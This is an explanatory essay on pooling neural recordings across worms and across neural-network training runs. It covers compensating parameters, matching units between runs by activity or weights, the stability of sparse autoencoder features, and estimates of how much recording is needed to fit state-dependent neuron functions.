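One way to pool the data is to average each parameter across worms and build one simulated worm from the averages. The alternative is to estimate how often each combination of parameter values occurs and draw many simulated worms from that distribution.

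Averaging data from different worms can produce a model that works like none of them. Suppose neuron X drives neuron Y, and Y drives neuron Z. Y's response is *a* times X's activity, and Z's response is *b* times Y's, so the effect of X on Z is *ab*. Suppose normal behaviour requires *ab* = 9. One worm has *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, another has *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, and both behave normally. Averaging them gives *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, so *ab* = 25, nearly three times the required value.

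The size of the error follows from a standard identity:

mean of *ab* = (mean of *a*) × (mean of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is the average product of the two parameters' deviations from their means. Here *a* is 4 below its mean and *b* is 4 above in one worm, and the reverse is true in the other, so the covariance is −16 and the mean product is 25 − 16 = 9. Averaging the parameters first omits the −16. If the worms differed much less, with values of (2.9, 3.1) and (3.1, 2.9), the average worm would give 9 and the real ones 8.99, a negligible difference.

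The error comes from averaging the local functions before combining them. The effective function from X to Z is 9 in both worms, so its average is also 9, which is correct. An atlas of average effective functions can therefore show accurately what stimulating X usually does to Z, even when a simulation built from average local functions would be badly wrong.

Using a distribution avoids the error only if it includes the relationship between the parameters. If one experimenter measures *a* in some worms and another measures *b* in different worms, they learn that each parameter is 1 in half of all worms and 9 in the rest. They don't learn that a low *a* always goes with a high *b*. Drawing the two values independently produces four kinds of simulated worm in equal numbers:

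| *a* | *b* | Effect of X on Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 |

Half of them fail, and the average effect is 25 again.

Real circuits may well compensate in this way. In simulations of a small crustacean circuit, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) found that very different properties of neurons and synapses could produce nearly the same activity. Haspel and colleagues cite this work to explain why nobody can recover a worm's parameters from its behaviour. This is also a problem for pooling, because worms that behave alike may have different parameters. It is still unclear how much of the variation between worms consists of differences that compensate for one another.

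### What to measure in the same worm

To avoid the error, an experimenter has to measure *a* and *b* in the same worm, and in enough worms to estimate how they vary together. The experimenter doesn't have to measure every parameter in each worm. Since the microscope records the whole head, the experimenter can stimulate X to see how Y responds, and stimulate Y to see how Z responds. A 40-minute session could include eight stimulations of each of ten chosen neurons. Repeats are necessary because responses also vary between trials in the same worm, and with one trial per worm that variation would look like a difference between worms.

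The existing atlas isn't well suited to this because Randi and colleagues chose most of their targets at random. Even if all 113 sessions had lasted 40 minutes and every neuron had been available, any two given neurons would both have been stimulated in only about 12 per cent of worms, or 13 animals. A correlation estimated from 13 animals has a standard error of nearly 0.3 when the true value is zero, so only very strong compensation would stand out.

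No one can measure every relationship between parameters either. Haspel and colleagues guess that one neuron's input-output function may need 10,000 parameters, which would form about 50 million pairs. Concentrating on parameters along the same pathway makes more sense, because a change in one could compensate for a change in another. In an artificial network, an experimenter can measure every unit in a single training run, so the problem arises only when someone combines runs.

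Activity and wiring should also come from the same worm where possible. Because so many connections vary between worms, an experimenter who compares one worm's responses with another's wiring may attribute a missing response to a weak synapse when the recorded worm never had that synapse. Haspel and colleagues suggest mapping a fraction of the recorded worms by expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve fine detail. Even a few dozen such worms would help show how much of the variation in responses comes from the wiring.

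Finally, differences between laboratories can be mistaken for differences between worms. Haspel and colleagues warn that results may depend on the worms' genetic background, the microscope and how much of the indicator the neurons produce. They suggest either common standards across laboratories or one central site, though a central site could introduce its own undetected peculiarities. Recording worms from the same stock in each laboratory would give a direct estimate of how much of the variation comes from the equipment.

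## Matching units between training runs

A worm neuron's name identifies the same cell in every animal. Artificial neurons are numbered only by their row in a weight matrix, so anyone pooling data from several training runs has to find out which units correspond, if any do.

### Why a neuron's number is arbitrary

Take a layer of two neurons with one input, x, and one output, y:

neuron 1 = max(0, x − 1)

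neuron 2 = max(0, 2x)

y = 3 × neuron 1 − neuron 2

At x = 2 the neurons have activations of 1 and 4, so y = −1. Swapping the two neurons, along with their input and output weights, makes neuron 1 max(0, 2x) with an output weight of −1 and neuron 2 max(0, x − 1) with an output weight of 3. The output is the same sum in a different order, so y is unchanged for every x.

Suppose these two versions came from two training runs, and an experimenter pooled their results by neuron number. At x = 2, ablating "neuron 1" by setting it to zero lowers y by 3 in one run and raises it by 4 in the other. The average is a rise of 0.5, which is wrong for both runs. Averaging the weights also fails, because both neurons become max(0, 1.5x − 0.5) with an output weight of 1, so y at x = 2 is 5 instead of −1.

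A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, all of which give the same function. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so its number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits. Because the starting weights are random and training treats all the neurons in a layer alike, every order is equally likely. The attention heads in a layer are also interchangeable, because the network adds up their outputs.

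### Rotating the residual stream

The numbers in the residual stream are even more arbitrary, because in many transformers one can rotate the whole stream without changing the output. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 0), which gives 3. A rotation turns the stream into (5, 0) and the weights into (0.6, −0.8), so the neuron still reads 5 × 0.6 = 3. *ARO* (2026) explains that this works only if one rotates every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it together.

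The possible obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, used in Llama and Qwen models, divides the stream by a measure of its size, which rotation doesn't change. For example, rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) keeps its length at 5. Models usually then multiply each number by its own learned scale, so one has to merge those scales into the neighbouring weights before rotating, as *QuaRot* (2024) does. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, and rotation does change the mean, in this example from 3.5 to 2.5. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

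There is less freedom if the learned scales are left in place. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that, with RMSNorm, the stream's coordinates (its individual numbers) can then be reordered and have their signs flipped, but cannot be mixed, provided the scales differ from one coordinate to another. Coordinate 17 in one model could be minus coordinate 203 in another. Sweeney scrambled the coordinates of several models in a known way and tried to recover the original order from the models' activity. A method that ignored sign flips recovered just under half of the order, while one that allowed for them recovered all of it.

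MLP neurons can't be rotated like this, because the network applies its nonlinear rule to each neuron separately. Suppose the rule replaces negative values with zero, and the weighted sums for two neurons are 1 and −1. Without rotation, the output is (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the rule doesn't change, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotated layer computes a different function.

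Individual neurons are a less arbitrary choice of unit than the coordinates of the residual stream, because one can reorder neurons, and with some activation functions rescale them, but any other redefinition changes what the network computes. A whole attention head is also a reasonable unit. The individual numbers inside a head are not, because one can mix them by any invertible transformation and adjust the head's weights to compensate, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Experiments are still needed to show whether two runs use their neurons in the same way.

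### Copies, reruns and different models

The difficulty of matching depends on how the networks are related. It is easiest between copies from a single run, including checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and fine-tuned versions (copies trained further on new data). Training changes the weights without reordering the rows, so neuron 1,000 in a copy is a continuation of neuron 1,000 in the original. Sweeney compared models fine-tuned from the same base and found that between 96.2 and 100 per cent of the residual coordinates had kept their positions.

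For fine-tuned copies of the same model, a unit's number is better evidence of its match than the result of a matching algorithm. Sweeney fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model for 1,500 steps with a known correspondence between their coordinates. Matching the finished models by their activity recovered only 60.3 per cent of that correspondence. Matching each checkpoint to the next and chaining the results recovered 91.1 per cent, and keeping the original record preserved all of it.

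A unit can keep its number while its role changes as training continues. The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) studied five GPT-2 small models from different runs at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Over 80 per cent of the neurons that closely matched a neuron in another run at one checkpoint still did at a later one. The figure was above 90 per cent in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones. A neuron whose role had changed would probably have lost its match, so these neurons seem fairly stable. But they are only about 5 per cent of the total, and the result is little evidence about the rest. An experimenter should repeat a sample of the perturbations before reusing a map on a fine-tuned copy.

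Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, are the closest equivalent to genetically identical worms raised together. They share an architecture and training data, but a neuron's index in one run can't be used to find its counterpart in another. Models with different architectures or data are more like different species, and may not have the same number of neurons.

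### Matching by activity

The usual way to match neurons is to run the same millions of tokens of text through both networks and match each neuron in network A to the neuron in network B whose activity correlates with it most strongly. If the two models split text into different tokens, the experimenter can average each neuron's activity over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models, as Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) do in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*.

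The experimenter then needs a rule for turning correlations into matches. Matching each unit in A to its most correlated unit in B lets several units in A share the same match. Requiring one-to-one matches prevents this but can force poor matches, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) describe in *Convergent Learning*. Suppose one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five. Five pairs may match well, but the sixth unit is paired with one that is left over, which may have nothing to do with faces. Dravid and colleagues keep a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. This removes many of the leftover pairs, but a mutual best match can still be poor because the rule sets no minimum correlation.

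A high correlation shows only that two neurons respond to the same text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found neurons in late layers that raise the logits of a set of tokens, such as years, and others that lower them. The neurons that lower them are active far more often when the next token does belong to that set. Two neurons from different runs could therefore be strongly correlated but push the output in opposite directions.

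Correlation is also insensitive to rare uses of a neuron. Suppose two neurons are both active on the same 1 per cent of tokens, and each is also active on a separate 0.01 per cent. Their correlation is 0.99, although they do unrelated things on the rare tokens. The match is useless if the experimenter cares about behaviour on those tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this pattern as one explanation for the many near-duplicate neurons they found within a single model.

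The remedy is to perturb both units in a matched pair on the same prompts and compare the effects. The effects should agree more closely than those of control pairs that are active about as often. This takes more work than correlating activities, and most matching studies have not done it. Sweeney did something similar for residual coordinates in two separately trained generations of Qwen models. Across this comparison and a similar one between two TinyLlama models, only 0.5 to 3.1 per cent of coordinates had a match that was stable across different sets of prompts. Some of these matches were negative, meaning that one coordinate rose when the other fell. Interventions on the negatively matched coordinates carried over to the second model when Sweeney reversed their sign, but otherwise had almost no effect or a slightly opposite one.

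### Matching by weights

Another approach is to reorder all the neurons of one network so that its weights resemble the other's as closely as possible. Two neurons with similar input and output weights should have similar functions. Reordering doesn't change what a network computes, so the experimenter can check for mistakes by confirming that the network's outputs are unchanged.

Researchers often judge the alignment by averaging the weights of the two networks and measuring how much worse the result is:

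barrier = loss of the averaged network − average of the two networks' losses

In the two-neuron example, averaging without reordering gave 5 instead of −1, but after a swap the weights are identical and the barrier is zero. (Strictly, the barrier is the largest such difference over all mixtures of the two networks, not just the equal one.)

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reported zero barrier between independently trained image networks after reordering their units. They argued that such networks are often nearly the same apart from the order of their units, although they also gave a counterexample. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) later found that merging networks this way reduced performance much more than *Git Re-Basin* had reported. In transformers, reordering alone often leaves a substantial barrier. Theus and colleagues found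 low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models when they also rotated the residual stream.

A low barrier is good evidence that two networks have a lot in common as a whole, but it doesn't show that each pair of matched units has the same effects. The algorithm gives every neuron a partner whether or not a suitable one exists, and a network with spare units may work well despite many bad pairs. One of Theus and colleagues' methods also adjusted the alignment to reduce the loss directly, so it could produce a good averaged network without pairing units that have the same effects. An experimenter who wants to pool perturbation data still has to test the pairs.

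### How many neurons have a counterpart

In 2015, Li and colleagues trained four networks to classify photographs, starting from different random weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. In the first layer, the best-matched pairs of units from different networks had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched around 0.3, so each network had learned some features that the others lacked. They also found that groups of units in different networks could represent the same information even when the individual units differed.

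Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they took the best correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly rotating that model's neurons. The difference would be about zero if individual neurons matched no better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold.

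Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to a single word or part of a word. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, a position in the text or a topic such as medicine. For 18 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responded to tokens starting with that letter.

In a June 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues studied models of up to about 30 billion parameters, including pairs with different architectures and training data. They call neurons that are each other's best match "Rosetta Neurons".

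| Networks compared | Rule for a match | Neurons matched (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, five seeds | Correlation 0.5 above baseline | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 small, five seeds | Correlation 0.5 above baseline | 4.2 |
| Pythia-160M, different seeds | Correlation 0.5 above baseline | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | Mutual best match | 8.6 |
| Pythia-410M, two seeds | Mutual best match | 5.3 |
| Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small | Mutual best match | 7.2 |

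The two figures for Pythia-160M with different seeds differ almost sevenfold, so the share of matched neurons depends heavily on the matching rule. More surprisingly, the mutual-match figure falls only a little when GPT-2 replaces the second Pythia model. Some neurons seem to reflect the text that models learn from more than the details of any one model. But the mutual-match rule sets no minimum correlation, so matches between different architectures could be weaker without lowering the count.

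If the correlations were independent random numbers, about half the neurons would have a mutual best match by chance. Real correlations are not independent, so Dravid and colleagues had to measure the chance rate. When they shuffled the text positions in one model, which destroys any real correspondence, they found about 20 to 100 matches. Two untrained networks the size of Pythia-160M gave 97 matches, compared with 3,156 after training. The number of matches is therefore well above chance.

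Larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The number of matches grows as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many matches, and the matched share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. In very large models, an experimenter can expect to match only a small percentage of the neurons.

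To test whether the matched neurons matter, Dravid and colleagues zeroed the activity of the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M, out of 36,864, that matched GPT-2. Perplexity rose sharply. It rose much less when they instead zeroed five random sets of unmatched neurons, each with the same number of neurons from the same layers. Zeroing can exaggerate a neuron's importance, but Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are mostly inactive, so zero is probably close to their usual activity.

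The experiment shows that matched neurons are more important on average than unmatched ones, at least in this small model. It doesn't show whether their partners in GPT-2 have the same effects, because the researchers perturbed only Pythia. It also doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour depends on the unmatched 93 per cent of neurons, because each control set contained only 7 per cent.

Nandan and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that were not universal in their GPT-2 models. They report that this barely changed the output, while zeroing the universal 5 per cent changed it substantially. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe, and somebody should repeat the experiment with mean ablation before anyone relies on the result.

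### Learned features and the seed

If individual neurons rarely match, the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts might match better. But an SAE also starts from random weights, so its features can differ even within a single network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activity from the same model, in the same order, and changed only the SAE's random seed. The SAEs learned different sets of features.

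Paulo and Belrose compared features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different training runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They counted a feature as shared if its input weights and its output pattern both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42 per cent of them. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

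Many of the unshared features had clear and accurate descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to a person may not appear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activity rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent of features appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent appeared in almost none. These figures look better than the earlier ones partly because this study compared only the output patterns. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at around 8 per cent.

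Removing a random set of stable features damaged both the SAE's reconstruction of the activity and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable features' higher activation rate can't explain this. They are active on 0.44 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.18 per cent for unstable features, so the unstable sets, which were four times as large, accounted for more activations in total. The unstable features mostly responded to details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

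Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest why some features fail to reappear. A subspace is the set of all patterns made by mixing a few basic ones, like a plane within a room. If 20 features lie in the same subspace, many different sets of directions will describe it about equally well, and each SAE may settle on a different set. They built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one subspace. The 80 reappeared almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the subspace itself.

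In GPT-2, the unstable features from one SAE spanned roughly the same subspace as those from another. This fits the explanation, but the subspace is large. By one measure it fills 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies within it narrows down the feature's direction very little. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

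An experimenter can make features more reproducible by choosing a different type of SAE. Older SAEs, which use a penalty to keep most features at zero, are more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features. In GPT-2, 81 per cent of the older SAEs' features were stable, compared with 52 per cent for TopK, but the older SAEs reconstructed the network's activity less accurately.

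A shared dictionary may avoid this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. It reconstructed the network's activity almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This solves the problem only within one network. To pool features from networks trained in different runs, an experimenter also has to match the networks or fit one dictionary to all of them.

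Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of these features could still score highly, but few features reappeared from one SAE to another. Reappearance is therefore a better test than description scores of whether a feature reflects something in the network, although researchers still have to perturb a stable feature to find out what it does.

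### Shared units or shared subspaces

These results support two views of what training runs have in common. In the first, a minority of important units recurs and the rest are specific to each run. In the second, runs share subspaces or algorithms, and the individual units are mostly accidental. Gurnee and colleagues lean towards the second view, and treat the low share of universal neurons they found as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour.

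The best evidence that recurring units matter is that ablating them does more damage than ablating units that don't recur, and that some are highly specific. Dravid and colleagues used a single matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in six languages. It scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect, while an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, little better than random selection.

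The evidence for shared organisation is more varied. Li and colleagues found common subspaces in image networks, and independently trained GPT-2 models can be averaged with little loss after rotation. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in small language models trained from four seeds, although one group of spacing tokens developed differently between runs.

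Han and colleagues provide evidence from much larger models without matching any neurons. In each of six models, they measured how much every pair of their 46 tasks overlapped in the neurons it relied on, then compared the ranking of pairs between models. Any two pairs of tasks were in the same order in two models about 85 per cent of the time (a Kendall's tau of 0.70). When pairs were ranked by how much ablating one task's neurons damaged the other task, the figure was about 80 per cent. So an experimenter can expect arithmetic and logic to share more neurons than arithmetic and grammar in a new model of this kind, but the result doesn't help to find those neurons.

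It is harder to show that two networks share an algorithm than to show that they share subspaces. Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, and Gurnee and colleagues cite studies in which small networks learned different algorithms for the same task. Similar organisation is consistent with a shared algorithm but doesn't prove it.

The two views mostly describe different units, so they conflict less than they seem to. A small share of neurons and a larger share of SAE features recur well enough to be worth testing one by one. The view that only the organisation is shared fits the evidence better for the other neurons, which make up more than 90 per cent of the total. It is still unknown how much of a network's behaviour the recurring neurons can produce on their own. A direct test would be to keep only those neurons and replace the activity of each of the others with its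 mean.

For pooling, this means that the experimenter should choose the level of detail according to how the networks are related:

| Relation between networks | What the unit's number shows | What can be pooled | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and fine-tuned copies of one run | It is the same unit, though its role may have drifted | Effects of individual neurons and heads, and of features if every copy uses the same SAE | Repeat a sample of perturbations in each copy, and check that the SAE still copies the activity accurately |
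| Runs that differ only in random seed | Nothing | Effects of the matched minority of neurons (about 1 to 9 per cent in small models), and of matched features or subspaces | Perturb both members of each pair on the same prompts and compare the effects with those of control pairs |
| Different architectures or training data | Nothing | General patterns, such as which tasks share neurons, and the effects of those matched neurons that pass a perturbation test | Align the text where the tokens differ, measure the chance rate of matching, then perturb both members of each pair |

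## Fitting state-dependent input-output functions

Once the neurons have been identified and the recordings combined into one dataset, the worm programme still has to fit a function for each neuron. How much recording this takes depends mostly on how complicated the functions are. Haspel and colleagues estimate the amount in an appendix to their proposal, but several of their assumptions can change the estimate tenfold or more.

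### Weights and basis functions

They start from y = f(x) + noise, where the noise has variance σ², and write f as a weighted sum of K simpler functions, called basis functions:

f(x) = W₁g₁(x) + W₂g₂(x) + … (K terms in all)

The experimenter chooses the basis functions beforehand and fits only the weights. For a neuron with two inputs, a and b, the basis functions might be a, b and the product ab. Weights of 2, 1 and −3 would describe a neuron that responds to either input alone but not to both together, since 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. Ordinary regression can fit this nonlinear function because it is a weighted sum of known terms. Real neurons also apply a nonlinear rule to the sum. Haspel and colleagues argue that this rule is usually smooth and simple, so it shouldn't much change how much data is needed.

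If the basis functions are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then L observations give each weight a squared error of about σ²/L. The total over all the weights is about

σ²K/L

Errors in the estimated weights add this same amount, on average, to the squared error of a prediction. With 10,000 weights and a million observations, it is 1 per cent of the noise variance.

### Two inputs that move together

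The inputs in a real nervous system are correlated, which makes the error much larger for some combinations of weights than for others. The squared error is σ²/(Lv) for the combination that matches a pattern of joint activity with variance v, so the estimate is worse for patterns that vary less.

In the earlier example of a neuron with Z = pX + qY, X and Y each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The experimenter has 100 observations, and the noise variance is 1. Random stimulation adds a variance of 1 to each input independently.

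| | Recording only | With random stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of p + q | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Standard error of p − q | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Standard error of p | 0.71 | 0.08 |

Recording alone measures the combined influence of X and Y quite well, but reveals little about how much each contributes. Without stimulation, an experimenter would need 101 times as many observations to measure p − q equally well. At ten observations a second, that means 17 minutes instead of 10 seconds.

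A longer recording can solve that problem, but it can't correct for an unrecorded input. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) simulated two unconnected neurons that both received a slowly drifting hidden signal. Ordinary regression estimated a positive connection between the neurons, and more data made that wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

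Their remedy comes from statistics, where it is called an instrumental variable. The experimenter drives X with a laser that follows a random pattern, and uses only the part of X's activity that the laser caused:

effect of X on Y = covariance of laser and Y ÷ covariance of laser and X

Suppose X has no effect on Y, the laser, the hidden signal and X's own noise each add a variance of 1 to X, and Y receives the hidden signal at the same strength. Regressing Y on X then gives an effect of 1/3, however long the recording lasts. The laser is unrelated to the hidden signal, so its covariance with Y is zero and the formula correctly gives zero. The analysis therefore has to use the record of when the laser was on, not just the activity of the stimulated neurons. This matters in the worm because calcium imaging does not show peptides and the atlas recordings omit every neuron outside the head,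 so either could be a source of hidden signals.

A model can also fit ordinary activity well and still get perturbations wrong. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares two networks fitted to recordings from animals that had learned to lick in response to a signal. A generic network matched new unperturbed trials better than one restricted by what biologists know about excitatory and inhibitory cells. But its predictions of how a perturbation would change the probability of licking were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for the restricted network.

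### From ten seconds to 250 hours

Haspel and colleagues estimate the recording time as

c²KΔt

Δt is the time needed to measure a function with one weight, which they estimate at 10 seconds, or about 100 observations. K is the number of weights for one neuron, which they take to be 10,000. c is the ratio in size between the strongest and weakest patterns of input activity, and the formula squares it because the error depends on variance. They take c = 3 as the worst case under random stimulation. The result is 9 × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds.

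That is 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours (about 10.4 days), of continuous recording. The paper says "250 days" by mistake, but the plan to record 900 worms for 1,000 seconds each also comes to 250 hours. The same recordings are used to fit every neuron, so the total doesn't grow with the number of neurons fitted.

K is largely a guess, as Haspel and colleagues say themselves. They assume that a neuron has about 30 input synapses.

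| What the basis functions cover | K | Recording time | Worms, at 1,000 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each synapse separately | 30 | 45 minutes | 3 |
| Any pair of synapses | 1,000 | 25 hours | 90 |
| The estimate in the proposal | 10,000 | 250 hours | 900 |
| Many groups of three as well | 100,000 | 2,500 hours | 9,000 |

At 50,000 worms a year, one setup could complete even the last row in about nine weeks. But neurons also act on each other through peptides, without synapses. If any of the other 301 neurons might affect a given neuron, there are 45,150 pairs of possible inputs, and 10,000 weights wouldn't cover even the pairs.

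The other two numbers may also be optimistic. The atlas microscope took two images a second, not ten. At that speed, 100 observations take 50 seconds, which raises the estimate from 250 hours to 1,250. Because calcium signals last for seconds, successive images partly repeat each other.

The value of c is for random stimulation of the basis functions themselves, but an experimenter can only stimulate neurons. Light drives the product ab only when it reaches both a and b. If each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making the light-sensitive protein, stimulation gives ab about 150 times less variance than it gives a. Replacing c² = 9 with 150 raises the total to about 4,200 hours. Natural activity and worms with more light-sensitive neurons would each supply some of the missing variation. Without any stimulation, c could be 1,000 or higher, and the formula would give more than 3,000 years.

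In the proposal's simulation of 100 neurons, perturbations greatly improved the predictions. This supports stimulating at random but provides little evidence about the 250-hour figure. In each time step of about 20 milliseconds, a simulated neuron took a weighted sum of the latest activity, added noise and passed the result through a fixed S-shaped curve. Each neuron had at most about 50 inputs, with no interactions between them to learn. A single perturbation could also reach 50 neurons, whereas a flash in the proposed worms would activate about two.

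The experimenter can fit a model with fewer observations than weights if most of the weights are zero. *Compressed sensing-based approach identifies modular neural circuitry driving learned pathogen avoidance* assumed that only a few neurons matter, and estimated how much each of 87 worm neurons contributes to a learned behaviour from 29 strains of worm. In each strain, light silenced a different set of neurons. The method also assumes that the neurons' contributions add together, so it could miss a pair of neurons that can each compensate for the loss of the other.

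### Response kernels

The atlas contains fitted functions of a simpler kind. For each stimulation that produced a response, Randi and colleagues fitted a kernel, a curve that describes how activity in the stimulated neuron turns into activity in the responding one:

downstream activity = kernel ∗ upstream activity

The star stands for convolution. Each moment of upstream activity starts a copy of the kernel, scaled by the size of that activity, and the downstream neuron's activity is the sum of these copies. Suppose the kernel is 0, then 0.5, then 0.25, in steps of one second, and the upstream neuron's activity is 2, then 1, then 0. The activity in the first second contributes 0, 1 and 0.5. The activity in the next second contributes 0, 0.5 and 0.25, starting one second later. The downstream neuron's activity is therefore 0, 1, 1 and 0.25.

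A kernel includes the timing of a response, which the atlas's single average for each pair leaves out. It also separates variation in the upstream neuron's activity from variation in how that activity affects the downstream neuron. If the laser excites the upstream neuron only weakly on one trial, the downstream response will be weak too, but the kernel need not change.

Kinger and colleagues show that fitted weights are inaccurate when the fit leaves out past activity. Suppose a neuron's next value is 0.3 times its present value plus 0.5 times the value before that, plus noise. Fitting only the present value gives a weight of 0.6, twice the true weight, because the present value also carries information about the earlier one. A longer recording won't correct this error.

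Kernels are much simpler than the functions a full simulation needs. Doubling the upstream activity always doubles the predicted response, so a kernel can't describe a threshold. Each kernel also describes the combined effect of all the routes between two neurons. Even so, Randi and colleagues used kernels to predict which neurons rise and fall together in unstimulated worms, and these predictions were better than those from either the wiring diagram or a simulation built on it. The best result came from driving only six neurons in the simulation. The group chose those six because they gave the best match, so part of the improvement may come from that choice.

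### One pair of neurons, several responses

For many pairs of neurons, the kernels differed from one trial to the next, so the relationship between the neurons was not fixed. To compare the kernels, Randi and colleagues applied each one to the same standard stimulus and found that the predicted responses varied across trials and animals. They suggest that this variation comes from the neurons' state and recent history, and from differences between animals in wiring and gene expression. The data can't show how much each contributes, because the experiment did not control the worms' internal state.

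A map that ignores state has an error that more data can't remove. Suppose stimulating X changes Y by +2 when the worm is hungry and by −1 when it is fed, and half of the trials fall in each state. The average effect is +0.5. A million trials would measure that average very precisely, but every prediction from it would still be wrong by 1.5.

The remedy is to make the state an input. If s is 1 for a hungry worm and 0 for a fed one, then

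Y = −X + 3sX

gives the right answer in both states. The price is an extra basis function, sX. If hunger can alter all 10,000 weights in the proposal's estimate, the number of weights doubles and the recording time rises to 500 hours. Ten such variables with separate effects would take 2,750 hours. If every combination of the ten can have its own effects, there are 1,024 sets of weights and the time is 29 years. A state-dependent map is therefore practical only if few aspects of the state matter, or if they affect few of the weights.

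The experimenter also has to know which state the worm is in. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial, so averaging connectivity over trials misses changes that matter for behaviour. A summary of this work, *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity*, reports that connections between interneurons can shift without any obvious change in activity. If so, recording every neuron would not always reveal the state, and the experimenter would have to control it directly, for instance by feeding some worms and starving others. But these shifts are inferred from a model, and a stimulation experiment would test them better.

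The atlas may miss some connections altogether for the same reason. Randi and colleagues propose searching for latent connections that work only in certain internal states.

### Letting the wiring diagram reduce the work

Using the wiring diagram to rule out most of the weights also reduces the data needed. The linear model that Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted to the atlas data in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* allows a weight only where the diagram has a synapse.

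This restriction makes the fitting problem far smaller. Dvali and colleagues counted 3,250 wired connections among the 188 head neurons, or about 17 per neuron. Under the proposal's formula, K = 17 requires 26 minutes of recording, or about two hours at the atlas's slower imaging speed. The atlas has up to 75 hours of recordings, which is enough for a linear model of this size but far less than Haspel and colleagues want for nonlinear functions.

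Creamer and colleagues tested the model on new animals. They also hid some neurons from the model and found that it accurately predicted the hidden neurons' activity from the activity of the rest. This is useful because nearly every worm recording is missing some neurons.

But the model can't represent responses that depend on state. In a linear system, stimulating a neuron adds the same response to whatever activity is already under way. The model can still score 92 per cent in new animals because the score is relative to how reproducible the responses are. If hunger reverses a response in half of the trials, the measured responses will agree poorly with each other, and a model that predicts only their average can still score well. Creamer and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence about average responses in the atlas, but not evidence that state matters little.

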